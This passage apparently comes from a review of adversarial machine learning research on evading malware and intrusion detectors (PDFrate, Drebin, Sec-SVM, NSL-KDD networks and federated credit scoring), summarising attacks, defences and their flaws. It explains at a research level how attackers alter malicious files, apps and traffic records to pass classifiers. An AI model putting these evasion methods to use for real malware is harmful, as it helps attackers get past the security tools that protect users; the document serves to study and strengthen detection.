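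The surrogate in scenario F was a poor copy of PDFrate. It classified only 61 per cent of the Contagio files correctly, and it labelled more than a quarter of the 100 attack files harmless before the attacker changed them. The mimicry term may explain why the attack still transferred so well, since a file that resembles real harmless files is likely to fool other classifiers too. Šrndić and Laskov report no test without the term, so this explanation is a guess.

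An attacker who relies on a poor copy of PDFrate also misjudges their chances. In scenario FC, the attacker's own random forest gave the altered files a median score of about 18 per cent, while PDFrate gave them 37 per cent. With the real training data, the two medians were 29 and 28 per cent. An attacker in scenario FC who never queried PDFrate would therefore be far too optimistic and could not find out.

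Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowing the features contributes most to an attacker's success. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the attacker knew the features in all four scenarios.

### Training on the attack you expect

PDFrate's developers had considered evasion from the start. They imagined an attacker who knows the mean and standard deviation of the six most important features among harmless files, and who replaces a malicious file's values for those features with random draws from normal distributions with the same means and standard deviations. This attack severely reduced detection when they simulated it on feature vectors. They restored detection by altering some of the malicious training samples in the same way.

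Šrndić and Laskov repeated the feature-space simulation with the ten most important features and got similar results. But the attack largely failed when they made real PDF files, so the simulation had made it look much more dangerous than it was. They could set only five of the ten features, and changing more than one or two caused a growing number of unintended changes.

They then tested the defence by training a random forest on the random-draw attack. The forest detected that attack, but its detection rate fell below 10 per cent against the mimicry attack from scenario FTC. When they trained it on the mimicry attack instead, it detected that one. They conclude that the defence works against any attack the defender has correctly anticipated, but that it is unrealistic to expect defenders to anticipate attacks correctly.

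Retraining could work against the mimicry attack because the altered files still differed from harmless ones. The attacker had left many features unmatched and changed others by accident. The test may overstate how well retraining defends the classifier, because Šrndić and Laskov do not report what happens if the attacker plans a new attack against the retrained version. It may also understate how well retraining works in general, since each forest was trained on a single kind of attack, without the variety that helped the detectors in *REPLICANT*.

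### An "uncertain" label

Smutz and Stavrou noticed that most of the altered files received scores in the middle of the range, where few ordinary files fall. The trees in the forest gave conflicting classifications because the files resembled neither the harmless nor the malicious training samples. Smutz and Stavrou proposed labelling a file "uncertain" if its score lies between 25 and 75 per cent, and examining it by other means.

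With this rule, between 2 and 10 of the 100 files still pass as harmless in five of the six attacks, and 33 pass in the sixth, mimicry with full knowledge. The attacks already aimed for the lowest score they could find rather than stopping once the score fell below 50 per cent, but an attacker could try more than 30 harmless files.

Documents labelled uncertain create extra work for the defender. The version of PDFrate trained on Contagio gave that label to 1,611 of 99,727 harmless documents from a real network. It also gave it to 19 of 273 malicious documents and labelled the rest malicious. Smutz and Stavrou then took the 200 documents that scored above 25 per cent in a separate sample of 10,000 and added them to the training data with correct labels. The number of uncertain harmless documents fell to 209.

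The width of the uncertain range is adjustable. Smutz and Stavrou also tested a version of PDFrate trained on more than 100,000 documents from a university, using the altered files from scenario FTC. The attacker did not have this training data, so the test amounts to scenario FC. With no uncertain range, 84 of the 100 files passed as harmless. A range of 35 to 65 per cent reduced this to 12, and a range of 10 to 90 per cent reduced it to zero. With the narrower range, 0.26 per cent of harmless documents were labelled uncertain, compared with 1.27 per cent with the wider one.

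They also built a detector from 100 SVMs, each trained on a random selection of the features, so that an attacker who matched harmless files on some features would fool only some of the SVMs. When each SVM used a tenth of the features, the detector labelled 99 of the 100 files from one surrogate attack and 92 of the 100 from the other as malicious or uncertain. When each used an eighth, those numbers fell to 5 and 1. The attacker had prepared these files against a single SVM, so the results do not show how well the detector would work against an attack designed for it.

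Smutz and Stavrou's method did less well against reverse mimicry, an attack that Maiorca and colleagues had developed for PDF files. The attacker hides malicious content in a harmless file, rather than making a malicious file look harmless, and changes as little else as possible. Most of the features therefore keep their harmless values. Even with the uncertain label, 200 of 300 such files passed the version of PDFrate trained on Contagio.

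The university version caught all the files with an embedded program or script but missed 81 of the 100 that contained a complete malicious PDF. The online version of PDFrate did not decompress the embedded PDF. Once extracted, the same PDF scored 97.6 and 100 per cent on the two versions. A better classifier could not have solved this problem, because the features captured nothing about the hidden PDF.

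### Attacks without knowledge of the features

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, removed two of the earlier limits. Their attacker needs only a rough idea of the features and may delete or replace content as well as add it. The attack randomly changes the objects in a malicious file, taking new objects from three harmless files. It runs each variant in a virtual machine to check that the malware still makes the same network requests, keeps the variants with the best scores, and repeats the process.

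The target was Šrndić and Laskov's reimplementation of PDFrate, which used the 135 documented features. In about a week on one desktop computer, the attack found a working variant with a score below 50 per cent for each of 500 malicious files. Xu and colleagues had selected these from 10,980 files, excluding the rest mostly because they showed no network activity in the virtual machine. The 100 per cent success rate is therefore less general than it sounds, though they see no reason why the selection would favour the attacker.

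Running the files is a stricter check than Wepawet, which can recognise malicious code but does not show that it would run in a real PDF reader. The difference matters more here than it did for Šrndić and Laskov, because PDF readers ignored their insertions, while random deletions and replacements often break the malware.

For 155 of the files, inserting a single page object was enough to evade PDFrate. In one example, adding several pages lowered the score from 99.8 to 43 per cent. These pages were part of the document, so a detector that parsed files as PDF viewers do would have counted them too. Correcting PDFrate's crude search of the raw bytes, which had made the 2014 attack easy, would therefore not have been enough to prevent evasion. Xu and colleagues blame features that an attacker can change without affecting the malicious behaviour. A later section covers detectors that use conserved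 features instead.

A score of 43 per cent would fall within Smutz and Stavrou's uncertain range. The search stopped once it found a variant scoring below 50 per cent, but an attacker who knew about the range could continue it to look for a lower score.

Xu and colleagues' attacker needs the exact score of every variant, but a defender can withhold those scores. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes an attack that needs only the detector's label and a test of whether the file is still malicious. The attack ranks variants by how many random changes it takes to alter each of those two results, and it evaded detection with all of the same 500 files. Both attacks depend on many queries, whereas Šrndić and Laskov's attacker submitted each finished file once. A defender might notice a long series of similar files, unless the attacker can practise on a copy of the detector.

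## Android malware: making the attacker change more features

A defender who cannot rule out evasion may still be able to make it harder. If the attacker must change many features to evade a classifier, and each change risks breaking the malware, the attacker may end up with a program that no longer works. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues tried this approach on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps.

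Drebin inspects an app without running it, and is simple enough to run on a phone. It checks which of a very large number of text strings the app contains. Some come from the manifest, a file that declares the hardware the app uses, the permissions it requests, its components and the kinds of request they respond to. Others come from the compiled code, and include calls to sensitive system functions and network addresses. Each string is a feature, with value 1 if present and 0 if absent. Demontis and colleagues found more than a million features in about 127,000 apps, and kept the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between malware and harmless apps.

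The classifier is a linear SVM with the score

f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd + b,

and it labels an app malicious if the score is 0 or more. A feature with a positive weight counts towards "malicious" and one with a negative weight towards "harmless". The attacker can therefore lower the score by adding features with negative weights or removing features with positive ones.

As with PDF files, adding features is usually easier than removing them. An app can request a permission it never uses, and its code can include a web address in a function that nothing calls. A defender could respond by ignoring code that never runs, which would force the attacker to edit code that does run.

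An app that makes money by sending text messages needs permission to send them, so the attacker cannot remove that permission from its manifest. The attacker can hide some strings in the code, for example by encrypting a web address and decrypting it when the app runs, but the extra code may look suspicious. A careless edit can also introduce certain errors that make Android shut the app down when it checks the code. Demontis and colleagues therefore simulated one attacker who could only add features and another who could also remove them from the code, but not from the manifest. Both attackers changed feature vectors rather than real apps.

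### Five levels of knowledge

The researchers trained each detector on 30,000 apps and gave the attacker a separate set of 30,000 where the attack required data. They tested five scenarios, in order of increasing knowledge:

- Zero effort: the attacker sends the malware unchanged.
- Obfuscation: the attacker runs the malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that makes code hard to read, without knowing anything about Drebin.
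- Mimicry: the attacker knows the features and has their own collection of malicious and harmless apps.
- Limited knowledge: the attacker also knows the learning algorithm and trains a surrogate.
- Perfect knowledge: the attacker knows the detector's actual weights.

The last three attackers all sort the features by the size of their weights, real or estimated, and work down the list. They add a feature if it is absent and has a negative weight, remove it if it is present, can be removed and has a positive weight, and otherwise skip it. Because the score is additive, this order lowers it as fast as possible for an attacker who knows the true weights.

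The mimic has no classifier from which to take weights, so they estimate each one from frequencies:

ŵk = (share of malware with feature k) − (share of harmless apps with feature k).

For example, a feature found in 5 per cent of malware and 45 per cent of harmless apps gets a score of −0.40, so the mimic adds it early. A feature found in 2 per cent of harmless apps and almost no malware scores only −0.02, although an SVM may give it a large weight. The mimic may therefore add many common features that have little effect on the detector.

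Demontis and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless apps. The best detector then caught more than 96 per cent of unmodified malware, and Drebin's ordinary SVM did only slightly worse. Obfuscation with DexGuard never reduced detection below 90 per cent, because the tool leaves the manifest mostly intact and does not rename the system functions that Drebin checks for. An attacker with perfect knowledge, however, reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60 per cent by changing two features.

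The researchers plot the results of the limited-knowledge and mimicry attacks but don't state the numbers. Detection fell in both cases as the number of changes rose, and mimicry was less effective than the attacks that used more knowledge.

After many changes, though, the mimic's apps had nearly the same share of features present in each of Drebin's eight groups as harmless apps. Demontis and colleagues conclude, much as Maiorca and colleagues did for Flash files, that no learning algorithm could satisfactorily separate the mimic's apps from harmless ones. But the two kinds of app could still differ in which features occur together, even if their averages match in all eight groups.

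### Limiting every weight

The ordinary SVM was easy to evade because a few features had very large weights. Suppose the attacker changes K features, and let |w(1)|, |w(2)| and so on be the sizes of the weights from largest to smallest. Then

[f(x) − f(x′)] / K ≤ [|w(1)| + … + |w(K)|] / K ≤ |w(1)|.

The average fall in the score per change therefore cannot exceed the largest weight. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the largest is between 1/d, when all are equal, and 1, when only one feature has a nonzero weight.

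Demontis and colleagues' defence, Sec-SVM, sets a lower limit lk and an upper limit uk on every weight. Training finds the w and b that

minimise ½ Σk wk² + C Σi max(0, 1 − yi f(xi)),

subject to lk ≤ wk ≤ uk for every feature k.

Here yi is 1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a harmless one. The sum over apps penalises those that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The sum of squares keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between the two. Without the limits, this is the ordinary SVM problem.

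For example, suppose that b = 0 and an app scores 3.1. If the three largest weights among its removable features are 1.6, 1.0 and 0.6, removing those features lowers the score to −0.1. If no weight can exceed 0.2, 15 changes leave the score at 0.1 or more, so the attacker needs at least 16.

This assumes that the app still scores 3.1 under the new weights. With a limit of 0.2, it can reach that score only if at least 16 of its features count towards "malicious". Sec-SVM therefore needs many features that each provide a little evidence, even if some are redundant, whereas an ordinary SVM can rely on a few strong ones.

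To choose the limits on the weights, the researchers tried several values and compared detection with and without a simulated attack. They gave performance under attack only a hundredth of the importance of ordinary detection, so that ordinary detection would not suffer much. The chosen limits allowed larger weights for features typical of malware than for those typical of harmless apps. An attacker could then lower the score more by removing a malicious-looking feature than by adding a harmless-looking one. This pushed attackers towards removing features, which is harder than adding them.

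Attacks on the ordinary SVM most often added a system call for reading text messages, which is rare in the study's malware. Attacks on Sec-SVM instead most often removed a call that identifies the mobile network and appears in 46 per cent of the malware.

### Gain and cost

An attacker with perfect knowledge had to change 15 features to reduce Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60 per cent, compared with two for the ordinary SVM. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, although the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight was 0.5 on average in Sec-SVM, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary SVM.

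They also tested an older way of evening out the weights, which averages 50 SVMs trained on random halves of the features. It only reduced the largest weight to about 1 and gave less protection, but it was the most accurate detector on unmodified malware.

Sec-SVM detected slightly less unmodified malware than the ordinary SVM in this study. The drop in detection seems larger in the tests by Pierazzi and colleagues, who used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their ordinary SVM detected 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps, or 90 per cent, while Sec-SVM detected 4,108, or 69 per cent. They do not say that the two classifiers had the same false-alarm rate, so some of the difference may come from the thresholds.

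A version of Sec-SVM that used only manifest features, which the attacker could not remove, detected significantly less malware even without an attack. A later section covers detectors of this kind, including classifiers whose score cannot fall when features are added.

### When changes are cheap

Sec-SVM increases the number of features an attacker must change, but this protects the detector only if each change is difficult. Pierazzi and colleagues made changes easy by taking pieces of code from harmless apps and inserting them into malware, where the code never ran. Each piece contained a feature with a negative weight and also added side-effect features.

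Pierazzi and colleagues tried this attack on every malicious app that the detector had caught. Excluding apps on which their code-editing software failed, all the altered apps evaded both the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, but the resulting apps were similar in size and complexity to those made to evade the ordinary SVM. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features, as Demontis and colleagues had done, makes the defence look stronger than it is.

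It is less clear whether those apps still worked. Pierazzi and colleagues had checked that their altered apps installed and started on an emulator. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran the published attack on 100 apps per detector. It built only four altered apps for Drebin and none for Sec-SVM, and none of the four ran on a real phone. The team, which includes four of Sec-SVM's designers, traced the failures to incompatible software tools and repaired two faults.

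They also developed an attack that makes small edits instead of inserting whole pieces of code. It can hide calls and web addresses that are already in the app, and add permissions and calls that the app never uses. The attack ranks edits rather than features. Let Eij be 1 if edit j adds feature i, −1 if it removes it and 0 if it leaves it alone. Edit j then changes a linear detector's score by

Σi wi Eij.

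If an edit removes a feature with a weight of 0.5 but also adds one with the same weight, it leaves the score unchanged and doesn't help the attacker. An attacker who ranked the features separately, as in the 2017 simulation, would miss this.

To test whether the malware still worked, Scano and colleagues ran 50 pairs of original and altered apps on a phone. They simulated the same user actions in both and compared the system calls. The attackers in the following table knew the detectors' weights. Once the older attack had been repaired, every altered app evaded its detector.

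| Attack | Average features changed, Drebin | Average features changed, Sec-SVM | Apps that passed the behaviour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, repaired | 20.7 | 26.6 | 32 or 38 of 50 (the paper gives both) |
| Scano and colleagues | 1.0 | 6.2 | 46 of 50 |

With small edits, the attacker had to change about six times as many features to evade Sec-SVM as to evade Drebin. The difference was less than 30 per cent when the attacker inserted code, because the insertions also brought in many features the attacker had not planned to add. Sec-SVM's more even weights therefore gave little extra protection against this cruder attack.

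The small edits changed as few features as a simulated attack on feature vectors did, so simulation was a better guide here than it had been for PDFrate. Two of the four apps that failed the behaviour test also broke when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them unchanged.

Scano and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew neither the features nor the weights but could submit up to 40 altered versions of an app and see each score. The attacker could make up to 300 edits. On two collections of 100 malicious apps that the detector had already caught, the attack evaded Drebin with 94 and 96 per cent of the apps, and Sec-SVM with 96 and 95 per cent. They estimate success rates of 86 to 88 per cent after allowing for the 8 per cent of altered apps that failed the behaviour test.

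Spreading the weights evenly across features made no visible difference to an attacker who could make this many edits. Demontis and colleagues had expected that changing many features would often break the malware, but nearly all the apps in the behaviour test still worked. The altered apps also evaded some commercial scanners. On average, 27 per cent of the about 70 scanners on VirusTotal flagged an original app, and 13 per cent flagged an altered one. Signing the original app with a new certificate, without changing anything else, lowered the share to 22 per cent.

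### A competition between detectors

*DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The organisers tested them on 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022 and required a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent on harmless apps from the same years.

In one test, the attacker changed feature vectors, knew Drebin's features and could query the detector without limit. In another, the attacker altered real apps while preserving their function, but knew neither the detector nor its features. The table gives the percentage of malicious apps that each detector caught.

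| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 50 changed | 100 changed | Real apps, up to 100 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| C-PCT | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 |

Sec-SVM's detection rate on unaltered malware was about 2 percentage points lower than Drebin's. After 25 changes, Drebin caught six of the 1,250 apps and Sec-SVM caught 187, which is still only 15 per cent. Sec-SVM did better than C-PCT, a neural network designed to cope with changes in malware over time, on altered feature vectors, but worse on real apps. The feature-vector test therefore did not predict which of the two would better resist the attack on real apps.

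DeepTrust, which won the feature-vector test, combines two neural networks trained to different degrees on altered examples. Fixed rules determine which network's score is used for each app. If an attacker lowers one network's score, the rules may switch to the other's. The two networks have learned different patterns, so the same changes may not evade both.

Training on altered examples seems to account for much of the improvement. Used alone, the more heavily trained of the two networks caught 47.0 per cent of the apps after 25 changes and 12.4 per cent after 100, but it raised false alarms on 1.7 per cent of harmless apps, which would have disqualified it. Combining the networks lowered the false alarm rate to just below 1 per cent and improved detection after 50 and 100 changes, though not after 25.

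DeepTrust, an unofficial entry in that test, detected 77.7 per cent of the malware among real apps, almost the same as without an attack. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues take this as evidence that the defence works against practical attacks. But the attacker in that test knew nothing about the detector. An attacker who could query it reduced detection to 19.9 per cent by changing 100 features in the vectors. The attack by Scano and colleagues, which uses the detector's scores and usually produces working apps, would be a harder test, but they did not try it on DeepTrust.

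## NSL-KDD: taking control away from the attacker

The Android studies count how many features an attacker has to change. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) instead varied how many the attacker could change. They removed randomly chosen features from a simulated attacker's control and measured how often the attack still worked against a network intrusion detector.

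Their main dataset was NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a collection of network connections that dates from 1999. Each record describes one connection with 41 features and has one of five labels. One label is "benign", and the others are kinds of attack:

- Denial of service: overloading or crashing a machine so that others cannot use it.
- Probe: scanning a network for weaknesses.
- Remote to local: getting into a machine from outside.
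- User to root: gaining full control of a machine from an ordinary account.

Of the 41 features, 22 describe a single connection, including its protocol, service, bytes sent each way and number of failed logins. The other 19 are aggregates, nine over the connections in a two-second window and ten over connections to the same destination.

The detector was a neural network with two hidden layers. It had 123 inputs for the 41 features because each possible value of a categorical feature, such as the service, had its own yes-or-no input. It labelled about 77 per cent of the test records correctly, which was typical of neural networks on this dataset.

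### Choosing one feature at a time

The attacker knows the network's parameters and wants it to label an attack "benign". Sheatsley and colleagues adapted an earlier method that changes one input at a time. For each input i, their version calculates bi, the effect of a small increase in that input on the score for "benign", and oi, the effect of the same increase on the scores for the four attack classes combined. An input is a candidate only if bi and oi have opposite signs. The method picks the candidate with the largest |bi| × |oi|, then raises that input if bi is positive and lowers it if bi is negative.

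For example, an input with b = 0.3 and o = −0.2 gets a value of 0.06, while one with b = −0.5 and o = 0.4 gets 0.20. The attack would therefore lower the second input. The earlier method could only raise inputs or only lower them, depending on a setting. Allowing both made the attack more successful.

A repair step then checks the change against the connection's protocol. The researchers had listed which inputs occur with each protocol in the training data: 112 for TCP, 29 for ICMP and 27 for UDP. If the attack changes the service of a UDP connection to FTP, which runs only over TCP, the repair step switches the protocol to TCP and sets every input that does not occur with TCP to zero. The attack repeats until the network labels the record "benign" or the number of changes, including those made by the repair step, reaches a limit.

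These rules cover only which values can occur with which protocol. They do not check, for instance, whether two related connection rates agree.

Sheatsley and colleagues give detailed results for one network, trained on a fifth of the training data and tested on half of the test set. That half contained 6,416 malicious records. The network labelled 2,532 of them (39 per cent) "benign" without any attack, so the researchers attacked only the other 3,884. The success rates below cover only those 3,884 records.

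With every feature available, the attack succeeded on 100 per cent of the denial-of-service records, 99 per cent of the probes and 100 per cent of the remote-to-local records. The 2020 paper gives the rate for the remaining class, user to root, as "3.99%". This is probably a misprint for "3:99%", meaning 99 per cent for class 3, because the paper writes each rate after a class number and a colon. The 2022 journal version, *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* by Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, replaces the class numbers with names but still gives 3.99 per cent.

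The attack changed an average of 4.18 of the network's 123 inputs. It may have changed fewer of the original features, because switching from one protocol to another can change several inputs at once.

Nearly all the attacks set the service to IRC, an old chat system, and raised the count of operations on access-control files. Most records with these values in the dataset are benign, so the attacks were crudely mimicking benign records. The repair step accepts the switch to IRC because IRC runs over TCP. However, an intruder attacking a mail server has to use the mail service, so switching to IRC would make the attack fail.

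### Reusing the same changes

Because the attack kept choosing the same features, Sheatsley and colleagues tried applying one fixed set of changes to every record. They counted how often the attack had raised or lowered each input, and combined the most frequent changes into what they call an adversarial sketch. They tested the sketches on the half of the test set they had not used to make them.

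Some sketches that changed only three inputs made the network mislabel more than 80 per cent of the records. Sketches with six changes succeeded on every attempt against the network they came from. An attacker can apply a sketch without seeing the other features of a record, so hiding those features would have done little to protect this detector.

Sketches also transferred better than changes tailored to each record. The table gives the range of transfer rates from five networks, each trained on a different fifth of the training data. Each rate is a share of the altered records that had fooled the network the attacker used to make them.

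| Target | Tailored changes | Sketch with six changes |
|---|---|---|
| Another of the five networks | 51–93% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 24–49% | 65–98% |
| Support vector machine | 34–55% | 82–93% |
| Decision tree | 25–41% | 16–50% |
| Nearest neighbour | 17–44% | 19–59% |

The tailored attack stops as soon as the first network changes its label, so the altered record may be barely on the "benign" side of the boundary, and a slightly different classifier may still flag it. A sketch makes all its changes even if the first few were enough. Biggio and colleagues sought the lowest possible score for a similar reason.

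The same methods gave different results on images. Tailored changes fooled digit and traffic-sign classifiers in 94 to 100 per cent of attempts, but sketches that changed about 4 per cent of the pixels succeeded in only 24 to 44 per cent. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that network data is more fragile because it has few features and some feature values occur almost entirely in one class.

### Freezing features at random

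An attacker on a real network could not change every feature. Sheatsley and colleagues froze random sets of features rather than trying to decide which ones to rule out. They reasoned that if the attack still worked, it would not matter much which features an attacker could not change.

They trained a new network on all the training data and chose the 100 records from each attack class that it had labelled correctly with the most confidence. It had labelled only 17 remote-to-local records correctly, so there were 317 records in total. For each set size, they tried every possible set of frozen features if there were at most 1,500, and a random 1,500 otherwise, for a total of 55,723 sets.

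Attacking 317 records with each set of frozen features takes 17,664,191 attempts. The paper reports this as the number of adversarial examples "crafted", but it must include failed attempts, since one of the sets freezes all 41 features and leaves the attacker nothing to change.

The success rate began to fall significantly when the attacker controlled only about 12 features. With five, it was slightly below 50 per cent. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that tighter constraints would have little effect on the attacker's success. Their results support this for constraints that leave the attacker at least 12 features, but reducing the number from 12 to five lowered the success rate considerably.

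### Which features and how many

Sheatsley and colleagues report only the average success rate over all the sets of five features. An average of 50 per cent could mean that every set works on about half the records, or that half the sets work on nearly every record and the other half on almost none.

The following illustration, which is not theirs, takes the second explanation to its extreme. Suppose that five of the 41 features are decisive: an attacker who controls any one of them always succeeds, and the other 36 features make no difference. A random set of k controllable features then fails only if all of them come from the 36. The chance of success is

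P(success) = 1 − C(36, k) / C(41, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With five controllable features, this is 1 − 376,992/749,398, or 49.7 per cent. With 12, it is 84.2 per cent.

Controlling five features is therefore enough about half the time, but that rate is an average over attackers who control different features. An attacker who controls at least one decisive feature always succeeds, and an attacker who controls none always fails, even with control of all 36 other features.

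Other assumptions fit the reported results at least as well. One is that 13 features are useful and the attacker needs any two of them. The table compares the two models.

| Features controlled | Any one of 5 needed | Any two of 13 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 51% |
| 8 | 68% | 81% |
| 12 | 84% | 96% |
| 20 | 97% | over 99.9% |

If only one decisive feature is needed, the chance rises fastest as the attacker gains its first features, unlike the S-shaped curve of the additive detector. It has also dropped noticeably by the time the attacker is down to 12 features. If two of 13 are needed, the chance is still 96 per cent with 12 features, which better matches a decline that begins at about 12. The tailored attacks also changed about four inputs on average, which suggests that one feature was seldom enough, although the repair step made some of those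 changes.

The journal version argues that the fragility is not limited to a handful of features, so removing features may be a poor defence. This may be true, but the average success rate does not establish it, because an attacker who controls five features would have almost the same average if only five features were decisive. The results for individual sets could help settle the question. If controlling any one of five decisive features were enough, every five-feature set containing a particular one of them would succeed, compared with 43 per cent of the sets without it.

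Even if the attacker needed two of 13 useful features, the choice of features would still matter. An attacker could control 29 features and always fail if only one of them was useful.

### Random sets and real attackers

A real attacker does not control a random selection of features. Li counts 20 of the NSL-KDD features as directly controllable, nine as indirectly controllable and 12 as uncontrollable. A random set of 20 features would include none of the five decisive ones only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if the detector relied mainly on the server's replies, Li's 20 directly controllable features might include none of the decisive ones.

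The random sets also gave the attacker unrealistic powers. Since 19 of the 41 features are aggregates, a random set of five contains 2.3 aggregates on average, and only 3.5 per cent of such sets contain none. With nearly every set, the simulated attacker could therefore directly change at least one statistic that depends on other connections. Some aggregates are direct inverses of each other, such as the share of connections to the same service and the share to different services. Holding one fixed while changing the other produces a record that no real traffic could match.

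The researchers removed the frozen features from the list of features the attack could choose, but the published repair step can switch the protocol without checking that list. Some attempts may therefore have changed a protocol that was supposed to be frozen.

Other choices affect the success rate in different directions. The attacker knew the network's parameters, which made the attack easier. The researchers did not test an attacker who used a surrogate with some features frozen, so the experiment does not show how many features such an attacker would need. But the 317 records were the ones the network had classified most confidently, which are probably harder to disguise than ordinary ones. The attack also makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead, so a more thorough search might succeed with some sets where this one failed.

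The experiment changed feature vectors but produced no traffic. The journal version describes building traffic by hand to match an altered vector as intractable. It suggests that an attacker could use a commercial traffic generator, but does not test this. Nassiri (2026) ran a similar attack in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* and treats the results as evidence of a weakness in the model, rather than evidence that every altered record could occur on a network. The NSL-KDD results should be interpreted with the same caution.

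The age of the data also matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider NSL-KDD unrepresentative of modern networks because it lacks current kinds of traffic and attacks. A detector that relies on IRC use as a sign of harmless traffic would be a strange choice today. The general lesson that a detector may depend on a few features holds even with old data, but the figures of 12 and five features apply only to this detector and dataset.

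### Rules that link the features

The 2020 paper concludes that constraints on network data do not make a detector robust. Much of the same team reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021), which used a much larger set of rules learned from the data.

Their method starts with a large list of possible rules, each of which allows certain combinations of feature values. It then deletes every rule that any real record breaks. In a small example, it learns that the SSH service requires TCP, that NTP requires UDP, and that DNS can use either. Learning the rules takes much longer with many features, so the researchers cut NSL-KDD to 11 features, which lowered the network's accuracy from 77 to 70 per cent. The method found 5,330 rules for this smaller version.

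The team first attacked the network with projected gradient descent, which changes many features slightly at each step. If the result broke a rule, they used a solver to try to repair it by changing up to a fifth of the features. Each feature also had to stay within the range found in records of the same attack class. This limit was meant to keep the recorded attack functional, but a record can meet it without describing a working attack.

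After more than ten steps, at least 60 per cent of the altered records broke the rules, and in the worst case 82 per cent did. Enforcing the rules restored up to 34 per cent of the classifier's accuracy on a second dataset, of phishing websites, and also improved accuracy on NSL-KDD.

The accuracy figures count every record that the solver failed to repair as correctly classified. This is reasonable if the defender checks for impossible records and rejects them, but this check also causes false alarms. When the researchers learned the rules from the training data alone, about 1.7 per cent of the unaltered NSL-KDD test records violated them. The researchers suggest that these violations could alert a network's operators to changes in ordinary traffic.

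The team also tried an attack that changes one feature at a time, much like the 2020 attack. After ten steps, at most 10 per cent of its altered records broke the rules, and the solver could repair almost all of those. With projected gradient descent, nearly 60 per cent broke the rules. The rules were therefore a much greater obstacle to an attacker who changed many features at once. This helps explain why the two papers disagree, although they also used different rules and different versions of the dataset.

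Learned rules still leave out exact arithmetic relations. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) gives the example of packet counts, which limit the possible ratios of bytes to packets. Zhang and colleagues note that the 2020 sketches ignored such mathematical dependencies. They designed a reusable set of changes that respects them and tested it on 2018 traffic data. The target was a detector trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct decisions. The reusable changes were more effective than two standard attacks that tailor the changes to each record. Reusable changes can therefore work under stricter rules, though this comparison does not show how much the rules reduced the attacker's success.

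## Joint credit scoring: attacking without seeing the other party's features

In the NSL-KDD experiments, the simulated attacker could read every feature, including those it could not change. In joint credit scoring, part of each record belongs to another organisation, and the attacker never sees that part.

Suppose a bank wants to decide which credit card applications to approve. It knows the applicants' ages and incomes, while a financial technology company knows their deposits and how often they shop online. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*. In vertical federated learning, organisations that hold different features of the same people train and use a joint model without showing each other their data. To score an applicant, the bank sends the company the applicant's ID. Each party runs its part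 of the model on its own features, and a coordinator or an encrypted calculation combines the results into one score. The bank may pay the company for each prediction, according to how important the company's features are.

A dishonest company can enter any values for its own features. Unlike the attackers of PDFrate, it does not have to build a file that produces those values. It does not know the bank's features.

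They may be less hidden than they seem. If the joint model is a logistic regression, the score is

f = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b)),

where a is the sum of the company's terms and b is the sum of the bank's terms and any constant. A company that knows its own weights and sees the score can work out b. For example, a score of 27 per cent means that a + b is about −1, so if a is 0.5, b is −1.5. Luo and colleagues use such an equation, together with the model's weights, to recover a hidden feature exactly when there is only one. To evade the model, the company needs only b, however many features contribute to it. Here it could push the score above 50 per cent by raising a above 1.5. However, it would have to see the exact score and have the same applicant scored twice.

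### Inputs that dominate the joint score

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, describe an attack that does not depend on the hidden values of any particular person. An adversarial dominating input is an input from one party that fixes the joint output whatever the other party supplies. Formally, x_A* is a dominating input if

Var[ f(x_A*, X_B) ] ≤ ε,

where X_B varies over the other party's normal inputs and ε is a small number.

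For logistic regression, such inputs exist because the score flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose b is normally distributed among applicants, with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.5. For most applicants, b lies between −4 and 2. If a is 0, their scores range from 2 to 88 per cent, so the bank's data matters a great deal. If a is 10, they range from 99.8 to almost 100 per cent. The company can reduce the variance below any ε by increasing a far enough.

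Pang and colleagues give a similar proof for a split neural network, in which each party runs its own network and a coordinator's network combines their outputs. They assume that the coordinator has a single layer that replaces negative totals with 0. If the attacker makes its contribution negative enough, the output is almost always 0. This proves that the attacker can make the output constant, but not that it can choose the label. Both proofs also let the attacker change its features without limit. If changes are limited, a dominating input exists only when the limits are wide enough.

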